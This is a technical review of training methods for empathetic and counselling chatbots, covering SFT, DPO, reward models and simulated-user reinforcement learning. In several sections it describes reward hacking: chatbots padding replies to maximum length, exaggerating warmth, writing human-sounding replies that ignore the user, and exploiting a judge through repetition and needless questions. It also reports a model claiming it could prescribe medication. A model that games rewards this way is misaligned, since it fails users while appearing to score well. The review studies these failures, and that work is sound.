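In the last row G is negative, so the ideal chatbot would shift towards the pharmacist reply even though most raters found it less empathetic. The chatbot can learn this only if training includes the choices of the 18% who disagreed. Beikzadeh and colleagues kept only the winning label, so each pair pushes the chatbot towards the preferred reply, and the margin changes only how strongly it does so.

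They write that including safety in the objective stops a model from pleasing patients at the expense of safety, but a weighted sum can't guarantee this. With equal weights, a gain of 3 in empathy outweighs a loss of 2 in safety. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* describes a method that maximises one main goal while keeping the others above set minimums, which is closer to treating safety as a requirement.

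### Empathy and safety win rates

Beikzadeh and colleagues compared five trained versions of Mistral-7B with the untrained model and GPT-4o. For each test post, GPT-5 played all 50 test personas and chose between the replies from each pair of models. The reply that most personas chose won. The table gives each trained version's average win rate against the six other models.

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
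|---|---|---|
| SFT on the most empathetic reply | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| DPO on empathy | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Merged model | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Joint-loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |

The merged model combines the parameters of two models, one trained with DPO on empathy and the other on safety. Joint-loss DPO takes an empathy pair and a safety pair for the same post and adds their weighted log-probability gaps inside one loss.

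The SFT version used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trained it on the best of five replies written by Mistral. DPO trained on that reply and the worst of the five. Both methods used the same posts, candidate replies and judge, but DPO finished 73 percentage points ahead on empathy. On its face, this is much stronger evidence for training on comparisons than any study that used ESConv or ExTES.

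Training on empathy alone did not clearly reduce safety. SFT and DPO on empathy had similar safety win rates, with no significant difference when GPT-5 compared them directly (p = 0.540). Because ties were rare, the seven win rates must average about 50%, which implies that the two models without therapeutic training averaged roughly 17% on empathy and 37% on safety, below DPO on both.

Training for empathy lowers safety only in comparison with models that were also trained on safety. Multi-objective DPO scored 14.8 points higher on safety than DPO trained only on empathy, but 16.0 points lower on empathy. Joint-loss DPO was about as safe but significantly less empathetic. The merged model did worse than both. No SFT model was trained on replies chosen for both empathy and safety, so the experiment can't show that balancing the two requires learning from rejected replies.

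A single safety win rate may also hide a trade-off, because a chatbot could improve at one safety skill and get worse at another without its overall score changing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that GPT-4o gave more cautious advice, while GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis but sometimes said too much. In the nursing student's case, noticing the pills is a different skill from avoiding dangerous advice about them.

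### Therapeutic criteria against general rules of conversation

In a second experiment, Beikzadeh and colleagues tested whether criteria from therapy make better training goals than general rules of good conversation. They adapted the general rules from the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims: give the right amount of information, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. They used multi-objective DPO to train one model on the five qualities from the survey and another on the four maxims, with safety as an extra goal for both.

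When GPT-5's personas chose the reply they preferred overall, the therapeutic model had an average win rate of 74.1%, the maxims model 56.9% and the untrained model 1.1%. In the direct comparison, the therapeutic model beat the maxims model 65.5% of the time, according to Beikzadeh and colleagues' project page. A version with only four therapeutic criteria also beat the maxims model, so the extra criterion doesn't explain the therapeutic model's advantage.

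The comparison favours the therapeutic criteria, though, because every persona lists how important those five qualities are to the patient and omits Grice's maxims. GPT-5's input therefore included the therapeutic model's training goals when it chose. As a more independent check, 18 crowdworkers per post compared the two models' replies to 100 posts, and Beikzadeh and colleagues report results consistent with GPT-5's.

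Adding goals weakened the safety gain. Multi-objective DPO beat the untrained model on safety by 69.8% to 29.7% when empathy and safety were the only goals. With all five therapeutic criteria, its average safety win rate was 52.3%, against 46.8% for the untrained model, which was not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the extra goals diluted the training signal for safety. An automatic check found 3 toxic replies out of 600 from the therapeutic model and 7 from the untrained one, but toxicity is a poor test of safety here because a gentle reply can overlook the sleeping pills without using toxic language.

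### Who confirmed the gain over SFT?

GPT-5 produced the training labels, played the test personas and evaluated the responses. The personas were new, but DPO may still have trained Mistral to give responses that GPT-5 rates as empathetic, and patients may rate them differently.

The personas may also have been less varied than the people behind them. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients. Their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. Giving the model a real patient's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. Beikzadeh and colleagues' profiles also came from real people, so they probably preserved more variety than a one-line description. But questionnaire answers are not preferences between replies, and nobody checked whether the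 335 respondents would have made the choices GPT-5 made for them.

A persona may not influence the judge much either. In *APM* (2026), an LLM judge scored how well replies were personalised. It scored a large Qwen model 16% to 30% higher than a small one, although neither had any information about the user. Giving the judge a persona reduced this bias towards generally better replies but did not remove it.

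Majority voting can also make a modest preference look overwhelming. If each of 50 personas independently had a 60% chance of choosing a model's reply, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time. The 93.6% win rate therefore doesn't measure how much more empathetic the DPO replies were. Differences in length may also have contributed to the win rate, but Beikzadeh and colleagues don't report how long each model's replies were.

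SFT was also at a disadvantage because it trained only on the best of five replies from a model that already wrote such replies about a fifth of the time, so there was little new to learn. DPO can go further than its examples. If the preferred replies generally name more feelings than the rejected ones, the model can learn to name more than any of its training replies did. This could be an advantage of training on comparisons, or it could exaggerate whatever GPT-5 rewards. SFT on the best of 50 replies, or on replies written by experts, would have been a harder test for DPO.

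Six licensed clinicians compared replies from the therapeutic model and the untrained one on 100 posts, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the therapeutic model on all seven criteria, including on 85% of posts for empathy. Overall, most of them chose it for 64 posts, which implies 27 for the untrained model and 9 ties. This supports the training as a whole. But neither the clinicians nor the crowdworkers saw replies from the SFT model or the model trained with DPO on empathy, so the evidence for the 73-point gap between those two comes only from GPT-5.

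The clinicians also disagreed a great deal about which reply was better overall (kappa 0.048). Beikzadeh and colleagues point out that, on posts where the clinicians' vote was not tied, GPT-5 matched the majority 70.3% of the time, while individual clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues 65.5% of the time. But GPT-5 chose the therapeutic model for all of those posts. A program that always picked that model without reading the replies would also have scored 70.3%, so the figure does not measure GPT-5's ability to spot the posts where the untrained model did better.

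### Soothing rewrites of doctors' replies

Information is easier to lose in medical conversations, where a patient needs facts as well as comfort. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, started with real online exchanges between patients and doctors. In about 50,000 of them, they used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion while keeping the information.

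Tsai and Chen trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for one pass through the data with each method. SFT used the soothing rewrites, while DPO used them as the preferred replies and the doctors' originals as the rejected ones. KTO used the same two sets without pairing them. A language model specialised in emotion scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the trained models' replies were. Tsai and Chen also measured how many words those replies shared with the doctors' replies and with the rewrites.

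| Version | Emotion score | Word overlap with doctors' replies (BLEU-1) | Word overlap with rewrites (BLEU-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| Instruction only | 0.64 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 37.7 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 | 44.5 |

DPO had the highest emotion score, but its output overlapped less with both sets of replies than SFT's did. Adding an instruction to the prompt, without any training, matched SFT on emotion. Similarly, in *Rolling With Resistance*, an instruction improved attunement more than training did.

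Tsai and Chen suggest that the DPO model gained less medical knowledge because both replies in a pair already contain it. The DPO loss depends on the differences between the replies, which here are mainly in the soothing language. Marking a doctor's correct answer as rejected could even make its medical wording less likely. The problem may be how DPO uses the rejected replies, because the KTO model was also trained on them and kept as much overlap as the SFT model. Developers could add pairs in which the rejected reply is just as warm but lacks the key fact.

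Word overlap is only a rough measure of information, since a reply can share many words with a doctor's and still be wrong. Two sample conversations show the problem more directly:

- A patient with burning feet asked whether the nerve damage could be tested for and reversed. The SFT model suggested a possible cause, a neurologist and an MRI scan. The DPO model offered comfort, an appointment and unspecified treatments.
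- A patient feared HIV after a condom broke, despite several negative tests. The DPO model said it would prescribe antiretroviral medication, which a chatbot cannot do. Its reply was nearly twice as long as the SFT model's.

Two examples can't show how common such failures are, and the other models also made mistakes. The SFT model, for example, told the second patient that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV. Some of these errors may come from using such a small model. On this evidence, DPO preserved some of the medical content, but probably less than SFT did, while raising the emotion score by 0.03.

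### Training towards the individual user

Ye and colleagues tried to make support more personal by using DPO to train a chatbot on its own replies and its revisions of them for the particular user. They started with a model that had undergone SFT on ESConv and ran two rounds of DPO. GPT-4o scored replies to 100 ESConv contexts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Quality | SFT | One round of DPO | Two rounds of DPO |
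|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.08 | 3.42 | 3.56 |
| Empathy | 2.56 | 3.32 | 3.42 |
| Informativeness | 2.94 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Helpfulness | 2.72 | 3.16 | 3.22 |
| Coherence | 4.28 | 4.84 | 4.54 |
| Overall | 2.62 | 3.08 | 3.22 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Fifty students who chatted with the models also rated both DPO versions above SFT, and four graduate students preferred the DPO versions when they compared replies turn by turn. Unlike in the medical study, informativeness rose along with empathy, perhaps because the revision prompt asked the model to fix weaknesses of any kind.

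General ability declined slightly, with the average score on five standard benchmarks falling from 53.5 after SFT to 52.1 after two rounds of DPO. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, fell from 52.7 to 49.6. SFT can lower this score too, since a model trained with SFT on ESConv alone scored only 48.7.

The study can't show how much the comparisons contributed, because Ye and colleagues' training loss includes a large SFT term and they didn't test SFT on the revised replies alone. If a revision was more than twice as long as the original, they replaced it with the reply from the dataset. This limits the length advantage, but preferred replies can still be up to twice as long.

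It is also unclear whether the replies suited individual users better. The model predicted what each user would want, but no user confirmed the predictions. The students rated general qualities such as empathy and helpfulness. A direct test would show people replies tailored to them and replies tailored to someone else, without saying which was which. When a user in one sample conversation said that research was painful and lonely and that they wanted to drop out, the final model replied that "quitting isn't an option yet", which largely disregards what this person wanted.

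Real help-seekers' ratings suggest that some people are poorly served. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the ratings that help-seekers gave during ESConv conversations. In 18.6% of conversations, no more than 60% of the help-seeker's ratings were above 3 out of 5, and Fu and colleagues call these users the minority. This minority gave high ratings to 44% of messages that used emotional strategies, such as reflecting feelings, and to 33% of messages that asked questions or gave advice or information. For the majority, the figures were 94% and 91%.

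Both groups therefore preferred emotional strategies, but the choice mattered more to the dissatisfied users. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings would mostly learn from the satisfied majority and could underestimate that difference. But the researchers defined the groups by their ratings, so the minority may have had less skilled supporters.

A user's own choices may be a better guide to what they want than a profile. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted which of two replies each of 32 trained annotators would prefer. Giving the models examples of an annotator's earlier judgements, with the annotator's explanations, improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge given no information about the annotator. The replies came from a general dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the benefit for emotional support is untested. Distressed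 users may also not want to explain why they preferred one reply.

The right balance can also change during a conversation, but multi-objective DPO fixes the weight w before training. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights change at each turn. Its user simulator gives more weight to guidance when the simulated user is moderately aroused, and more to comfort when arousal is very high or very low. The resulting chatbot scored 88.9 for emotional improvement and 69.3 for cognitive growth, compared with 74.0 and 59.8 for the strongest method trained on emotional rewards alone. Comfort and guidance improved together, but the scores came from the same simulator that supplied the training rewards.

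## Can a reward model tell which reply is more supportive?

Training on a reward model's scores helps only if the more supportive reply usually gets the higher score. Researchers test this with pairwise accuracy, the share of held-back preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred reply above the rejected one. Random guessing would get 50%. Zhang, Eack and Chen trained reward models that reached about 98% on replies to counselling clients, but their test pairs were easier than the choices a reward model faces during training.

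### How PsychoCounsel-Preference defines the better reply

Real counselling sessions are private, and therapists vary in skill, so Zhang, Eack and Chen had language models from a pool of 20 write replies to 26,483 client messages. GPT-4o then scored each reply on seven principles: empathy, relevance to the client, clarity, safety, encouragement of self-exploration, support for the client's autonomy, and fit with how ready the client is to change. Two replies became a preference pair only if their overall scores were at least one point apart, which left about 36,000 pairs. Zhang, Eack and Chen called the dataset PsychoCounsel-Preference in 2025 and published it in the Findings of ACL 2026 as PsyCoPref.

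General reward models, which were not trained on these pairs, scored between 58% and 87% on the test set. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2, a general-purpose preference dataset, scored about 82%. Training on general preferences is therefore enough to rank most of the pairs correctly. Training on the counselling pairs also teaches a reward model how GPT-4o applies the seven principles. Less usefully, it may teach the reward model to recognise the writing style of the stronger models in the pool, which would raise its accuracy if those models usually win.

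Two therapists checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170. If both therapists chose a reply every time, they must have both supported the label on 164 pairs, both rejected it on 10, and split on the other 26. With two options and no consistent preference for either position, chance agreement would be about 50%, which puts kappa near 0.74. That is higher than most agreement between experts in this field.

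### What happens to accuracy without the close pairs

Both the 98% and the 87% depend on the one-point rule. Suppose a therapist agrees with GPT-4o's label 95% of the time when the scores are 1.5 points apart, but only 60% of the time when they are 0.2 apart. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the therapist will agree with 77.5% of the labels. If the researchers discard the close pairs, agreement rises to 95%, even though the therapist is no better at judging replies. Discarding them also raises a reward model's accuracy, because the remaining pairs are easier to judge and GPT-4o is less likely to have mislabelled them.

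Discarding close pairs is sensible for training because it removes many labels that are little better than chance, but it also makes the test easier. A chatbot that already responds well may write eight replies to the nursing student that all name a feeling and ask a question. The reward model then has to rank them, even though PsychoCounsel-Preference would have left out most pairs this close.

The iterative version of DPO that Zhang, Eack and Chen used pairs only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight replies, but this may not avoid the problem, because random errors can also produce a wide gap. Suppose all eight replies are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest and lowest scores will differ by 1.4 points on average. A pair with that gap would pass a one-point filter, and the chatbot would learn from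 random error.

Accuracy figures from different tests are hard to compare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the same existing models score about 20 points lower on the second version of *RewardBench*, a widely used test of general reward models, than on the first.

### Training a chatbot on the counselling pairs

Zhang, Eack and Chen also used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, and compared its replies with GPT-4o's.

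| Version of the 8B chatbot | Win rate over GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 29.3% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 72.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 87.0% |
| Iterative DPO, with length constrained | 77.0% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so beating it is weak evidence of how the chatbot would compare with current models. The chatbot's large improvement over its starting point is more informative. Constraining reply length lowered the final win rate by 10 points, which suggests that longer replies account for some of the gain but probably not most of it.

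No version of the study includes a chatbot trained with SFT on the preferred replies, so the gain can't be credited to training on comparisons. The pool of 20 models probably included some that write better counselling replies than the untrained 8B chatbot, and imitating their best replies alone could have raised the win rate. A rejection-sampling baseline would have been easy to add for the iterative stage, since the chatbot was already writing eight replies and the reward model picking the best.

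SFT can greatly raise the empathy score that a reward model gives. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's side of conversations in a deliberately empathetic style. They then trained adapters, which are small add-on modules, to reproduce that style, with a separate one for each kind of task. They used reward models only to measure the results. On conversations about distressing, social or personal situations, Llama-3-8B scored 0.27 out of 1 without further training, 0.66 with instructions in the prompt and 0.87 with the SFT adapter. These scores are on a different scale from a win rate over GPT-4o, and the reward models had learned from the same kind of rewritten conversation as the adapters. Still, an SFT version of Zhang, Eack and Chen's chatbot might have scored far above 29.3%.

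### Why offline training rose and then fell

With offline DPO, the counselling chatbot improved at first and then got worse as training continued. This is how reward hacking appears in DPO, where the chatbot serves as its own reward model. Training keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected replies even after this stops improving the chatbot.

If preferred replies tend to be warmer than rejected ones, learning to be warmer helps early in training. Later, the chatbot can still lower the loss by exaggerating the warmth, and the fixed pairs don't label exaggerated replies as worse. Likelihood displacement could also contribute to the decline.

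Developers can stop training when quality peaks, provided they can measure quality in a way that doesn't share the training score's faults. Iterative DPO offers some protection because the next round of preference pairs can correct a chatbot that has started to gush, but only if the reward model gives gushing replies lower scores.

### A client with paranoid fears

One of Zhang, Eack and Chen's examples is a client who describes paranoid fears. A helper has to take the fear seriously without agreeing that the threat is real. They may also need to find out whether the client is safe, is sleeping, has taken something or is already seeing a doctor. A warm acknowledgement followed by an open question can satisfy most of the seven principles without checking any of these things. The reply contains nothing harmful, so it may not lose points for safety either.

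Combining the principles into one score can also hide a serious fault, as a weighted sum of empathy and safety can. Suppose GPT-4o rates each principle from 1 to 5 and the overall score is the average. A reply that gets 1 for safety and 5 for everything else averages 4.4. A plainer reply that gets 5 for safety and 3 for everything else averages 3.3. The difference is more than a point, so the pair would enter the dataset with the unsafe reply marked as preferred.

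### Judging replies from an unfamiliar model

The training and test pairs in PsychoCounsel-Preference come from the same process. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model on replies from a different source from its training pairs. Echo-N1 is a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters, built by the company NatureSelect. Its empathy reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning about what the particular user needs, then chooses between two replies.

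To make the training pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a human-written dialogue, inferred the user's personality and preferences, and wrote five replies graded from 1 to 5. The person who had annotated the dialogue checked the results. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies into a "golden" version, which became the preferred reply in each pair. Replies already graded 4 or 5 were not rewritten, because rewriting often made them worse, sometimes lowering them to a 3. Ye and colleagues' method, described earlier, usually labels a chatbot's revised reply as better than its first attempt, so its labels may often be wrong when the first attempt was already good.

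Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested several reward models on preference pairs made in the same way as the training data and on pairs with replies by a different model, Kimi-K2. WorldPM, the only one tested that outputs a numerical score, had been trained on the same preference pairs as the two empathy judges.

| Reward model | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B | 98.0% | 78.3% |
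| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained for this task | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Empathy judge, 8B | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Empathy judge, 32B | 93.3% | 69.0% |

The 32B judge lost 24 points on unfamiliar data and WorldPM lost 20, which means that much of what both had learned was specific to the training data. Training gave the 8B judge almost no advantage on unfamiliar data, where an untrained model of the same size scored 50.6%. Gemini held up best, but it needed prompts thousands of tokens long, which made it too slow and expensive to score every reply during reinforcement learning.

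The 69.0% is better than it looks, because the judges that write out their reasoning had to choose correctly twice, once with the replies in each order. Two independent guesses would succeed only 25% of the time. Averaged over the two orders, the judge's accuracy must be between 69.0% and 84.5%, depending on how often it got exactly one order right. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so order can't affect it. Its 78.3% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the table which of the two was more accurate on unfamiliar replies.

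### Subtle mistakes across six sessions of therapy

A reward model may also have to score replies that are bad in ways its training pairs never covered. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 118 courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), each with six sessions. Some cases came from textbooks and the American Psychological Association, others from a synthetic dataset. At each point in a case, the reward model receives a summary of earlier sessions and the latest messages, and has to rank the original counsellor's reply above flawed ones.

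Language models wrote the flawed replies to match 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. The flaws are meant to be subtle. A reply to the nursing student might be "It makes sense to feel like giving up. Plenty of people never get past a second failure." The tone is gentle, but the student could come away more hopeless. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

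*PRMB* has two tasks. One uses ordinary pairs, and the other asks the reward model to find the counsellor's reply among four flawed ones.

| Reward model | Type | Pairs | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Numerical score | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | LLM judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Numerical score | 83.7% | 60.9% |
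| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 65.1% | 40.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the lower figures on the right that pairwise tests overestimate how well reward models work. But some drop is inevitable, because the model has to rank the best reply above four others instead of one. If the top model's mistakes were independent, its 86.5% accuracy on pairs would give 56% on best of five, so its 67.0% is better than expected. Best of five is still more relevant to methods that pick the best of several replies, and it changes which reward model a developer would choose. DeepSeek is more than 8 points behind the top model on pairs but 6 points ahead on best of five.

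Reward models most often missed mistakes whose effects build up. They were fairly good at detecting judgemental remarks, which are visible in the reply itself, and at detecting when a counsellor belittled the client or did not listen. They did worse on replies likely to leave the client with more problems, less hope or unpleasant feelings, effects that come afterwards. Even the strongest models often scored below 65% on these replies when choosing from five.

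In every pair, the preferred reply came from the source case and a prompted model wrote the rejected one. A reward model could therefore do well by recognising one style of writing, or badly by favouring the polish of model-written text, without detecting the flaw either way. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of extreme length, which addresses differences in length but not in style.

*PRMB* also tries to show that a high score on its benchmark predicts better counselling. Each reward model picked the best of 16 chatbot replies, and an automatic measure compared that pick with the counsellor's actual reply. The reward models' ranking on *PRMB* correlated with their ranking on this task at 0.70, against 0.63 for the general-purpose RewardBench 2. The difference is too small to show that a specialised test predicts better, and similarity to one counsellor's wording is weak evidence of good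 counselling.

When GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge, reasoning step by step lowered its accuracy on best of five from 62.7% to 57.8%. Giving it relevant CBT material raised accuracy to 65.8%. The judge seems to have been limited more by its knowledge of what a CBT counsellor should do at that point than by its reasoning.

### When the more accurate reward model is worse for training

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried both WorldPM and their 32B judge in reinforcement learning. Results on their own test sets favoured WorldPM, but when they trained with it, replies grew within a few steps until they hit the maximum length, and the reward rose with them. This happened with both GRPO and its variant DAPO. With the 32B judge, the reward rose steadily without this runaway growth in length.

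Zhang, Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the training pairs, in which the preferred replies were usually longer. They checked by hand and found that longer replies often were better, so a reward model that relied on length would score well on a test made from similar pairs. But a chatbot trained with that reward model could make its replies longer without making them better. Length could then stop predicting quality, as could any other feature the chatbot was trained to produce.

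Their second reward model, which judges whether a reply sounds human, had a similar problem. One version was given only the reply, and another was also given the conversation. The reply-only version was slightly more accurate on the test set (90.8% against 89.5%) and far more accurate on a set of deliberately difficult cases (90.6% against 31.3%). But training with it led the chatbot to write natural-sounding replies that ignored what the user had said. For example, "Ugh, tell me about it, what a week" sounds human but is useless as an answer to the nursing student. Detecting this requires the student's message, so they could use only the version that was given the conversation.

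Two changes to the reward delayed the problem with WorldPM:

- **Comparing with a reference reply.** Instead of using WorldPM's raw score, the program rewarded the chatbot according to the probability that its reply was better than a fixed, good one. Runaway length began after about 4,000 training samples, compared with about 3,000 for the raw score.
- **Rewarding only a win or a loss.** The chatbot earned 1 if its reply beat the reference and 0 if it didn't. Once a reply wins, making it longer earns nothing more, whereas a continuous score keeps paying for each small increase.

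Neither change fixed the underlying problem, because a chatbot that can't yet beat the reference may still learn to pad its replies as the easiest way to do so.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that reward models that reason in writing are harder to exploit than those that only output a score. Their experiment compares only one of each, and the 32B judge also differed in size and training. LLM judges can be exploited too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small Qwen model acted as judge while another model learned to write human-like dialogue. The model being trained learned to raise its score by writing at great length, reaffirming details of the conversation, asking unnecessary questions and repeating recent messages. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too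 expensive to use in training.

Some of these tricks would be hard to spot in a supportive chatbot. Restating what the user said and asking about it are two of the eight ESConv strategies, and EPITOME gives up to 2 points for a good question. A judge that reads one reply at a time could rate a chatbot that does both in every message as attentive, even though a user could find it exhausting by the tenth message.

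Testing a reward model before training begins can at least show whether it relies on the easiest shortcuts. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of about 1,000 cases in which the replies are balanced for length and contain fewer stock apologies and reassurances. People rated each reply for empathy from 1 to 5, and a reward model passes if it ranks the replies in the same order. A test like this would probably have revealed WorldPM's reliance on length, but it would miss any shortcut that nobody thought to balance.

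### What Echo-N1's reinforcement learning added

Zhang, Sun and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, applied SFT and then ran reinforcement learning with the empathy and human-likeness rewards. An LLM judge compared the versions on emotional conversations. The SFT version beat the original model only 35.2% of the time, while the final version beat the original 79.9% of the time.

This is poor evidence against SFT, because only 4.45% of the SFT data consisted of high-quality companionship dialogues. Most of the rest was role-play, along with general material such as maths and code. The result does show that reinforcement learning can repair damage from a badly matched SFT stage. However, on a separate test of memory, consistency and common sense, the score fell from 45.5 to 29.1 after SFT and recovered only to 34.6 after reinforcement learning.

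The win rates are also hard to explain if each chatbot has a single level of quality. The original model beat the SFT version 64.8% of the time and lost to the final version 79.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the final version should then beat the SFT version about 88% of the time, but it won only 65.9%. The SFT version may have had strengths, such as sounding natural, that mattered when the judge compared it with the final version. A reward model that gives each reply one number cannot represent such preferences.

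In 30 longer conversations with simulated users, the final version met the researchers' criteria for success in 14 and the original model in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored those conversations and had also written the graded replies used for the empathy reward, so some of the improvement may reflect what Gemini tends to score highly.

### Predicting what users themselves feel

All the accuracy figures so far compare a reward model with an outside judge or with a label that follows from how the researchers made the pair. Shayegani and colleagues had rarer data, from 672 conversations in which people talked to an AI assistant about their own concerns and then rated its empathy. They trained one reward model to predict these ratings and another, the preference model, to tell GPT-4o's deliberately empathetic rewrites from its deliberately unempathetic ones.

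The preference model separated the two kinds of rewrite cleanly. The model of users' ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the real ones, accounting for about 18% of the variation between conversations. Its average error was about half a point on the original five-point scale. A perfect correlation was never possible, because two people may give the same experience different ratings. But the contrast between the two models resembles the one in PsychoCounsel-Preference between wide and narrow gaps. A reward model can be nearly perfect at recognising replies that someone deliberately made empathetic and still be rather poor at predicting whether a user felt understood.

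That weakens the main result of Shayegani and colleagues, who report that their adapters closed 73% of the gap between the empathy users wanted and the empathy they perceived. Users talked to and rated only the original assistants, and a reward model supplied the ratings for the adapted versions.

Reward models miss some preferences that vary from person to person. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven general reward models on everyday questions of taste and judgement. Their accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 68.7%, a much narrower spread than the 59.0% to 84.1% they achieved on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness. Models that were better at recognising correct answers were little better at predicting what people like. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward models reached 70% to 75% without any information about the user,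 because almost everyone wants some of the same things, such as clear and constructive answers. A judge given the user's own criteria reached 98% to 99%.

Neither benchmark is about emotional support, where people may find it harder to say what they want. Their needs also shift as they talk, so *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new scoring criteria for every turn.

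## Does reinforcement learning with simulated users improve whole conversations?

Even an accurate score for a single reply can mislead training, because some good replies only help later. Suppose the chatbot asks the nursing student, "What are you most afraid your parents will say?" The student may feel worse at first, and only three messages later admit that their parents don't know about the first failure either. "Don't worry, you'll pass next time" feels better immediately but doesn't help the student open up. A rater comparing the two replies without seeing what follows could reasonably choose the reassurance. Working out which earlier replies contributed to a later result is called the credit assignment problem.

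Scoring only the end of the conversation counts the delayed benefit, but it gives one number for perhaps ten replies and doesn't show which of them helped.

### Passing later rewards back to earlier turns

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, try to account for what happens after each turn when scoring it. Like Zhao and colleagues' CSO, their method searches a tree of simulated conversations. To value a strategy, the program tries it, continues the conversation for up to three more turns and averages the scores of those later replies. The average excludes the reply that used the strategy, so a question is scored only on the replies that come after it.

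CSO turned its tree into preference pairs. Zou and colleagues instead train the model to choose strategies in proportion to the rewards further down the tree. In the ideal solution:

P(strategy) = total final reward reachable after the strategy / total final reward reachable from this point

Suppose the search finds two endings after the question, worth 0.9 and 0.6, and one ending after a suggestion, worth 0.5. The model should then ask the question 75% of the time (1.5 / 2.0). The formula adds rewards instead of averaging them, so a strategy can also gain probability just because the search found more endings for it. A second ending worth 0.5 would raise the suggestion's share from 25% to 40%, even though its average reward would still be 0.5.

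The training loss checks these proportions over every stretch of the conversation, from any turn m to any later turn n:

loss = (log F_n − log F_m − [log p_m + … + log p_(n−1)])²

F is the estimated reward reachable from a given point in the conversation, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the strategy it used at that turn. In the example, F is 2.0 before the question and 1.5 after it. If the model asks the question only 40% of the time, the loss is (log 0.75 − log 0.40)², or about 0.40, and it falls to zero as the probability rises to 75%. The loss also covers longer stretches of the conversation, so a good ending can directly affect the probability of the first question.

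On ESConv, the full method reached a strategy F1 of 63.6, compared with 55.1 without this loss and 47.5 without supervision of the intermediate turns. These scores aren't comparable with those in earlier studies, because even GPT-4o without further training reached 55.2. Matching a crowdworker's strategies also doesn't show that early questions helped later in the conversation. Human judges preferred the system overall in 48.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o and preferred GPT-4o in 16.3%, with the rest tied. But they didn't compare it with an SFT or DPO version of the same model. The finished system also simulates several possible continuations before each reply, so part of its advantage may come from this lookahead rather than from training.

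### RLVER's simulated users

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach. Their chatbot talks to a simulated user, and its reward is that user's mood at the end of the conversation. RLVER builds on SAGE, a test of chatbots in which a language model plays the user.

Each simulated user has a persona (an age, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking), a background story about what went wrong and what they have already tried, and a hidden goal. The 500 training users and 100 test users share eight goals, which include getting useful advice, being guided to reflect, having someone listen, and hearing that they did nothing wrong. The chatbot never sees the goal, and the simulator's instructions forbid revealing it.

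After each reply, the simulator writes out an analysis of what the chatbot meant, whether the reply fits the hidden goal, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points and writes the user's next message in a matching tone. If the score reaches 100, the user says thank you and goodbye, and if it gets very low, the user leaves the conversation. Otherwise the conversation runs to a limit of eight or ten turns (the paper gives both figures). The reward is the final score divided by 100.

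Here is how a short conversation might go if the nursing student started with a score of 40 and had the hidden goal of being guided to reflect. The messages and scores are invented.

| Chatbot's reply | Simulated student's reaction | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
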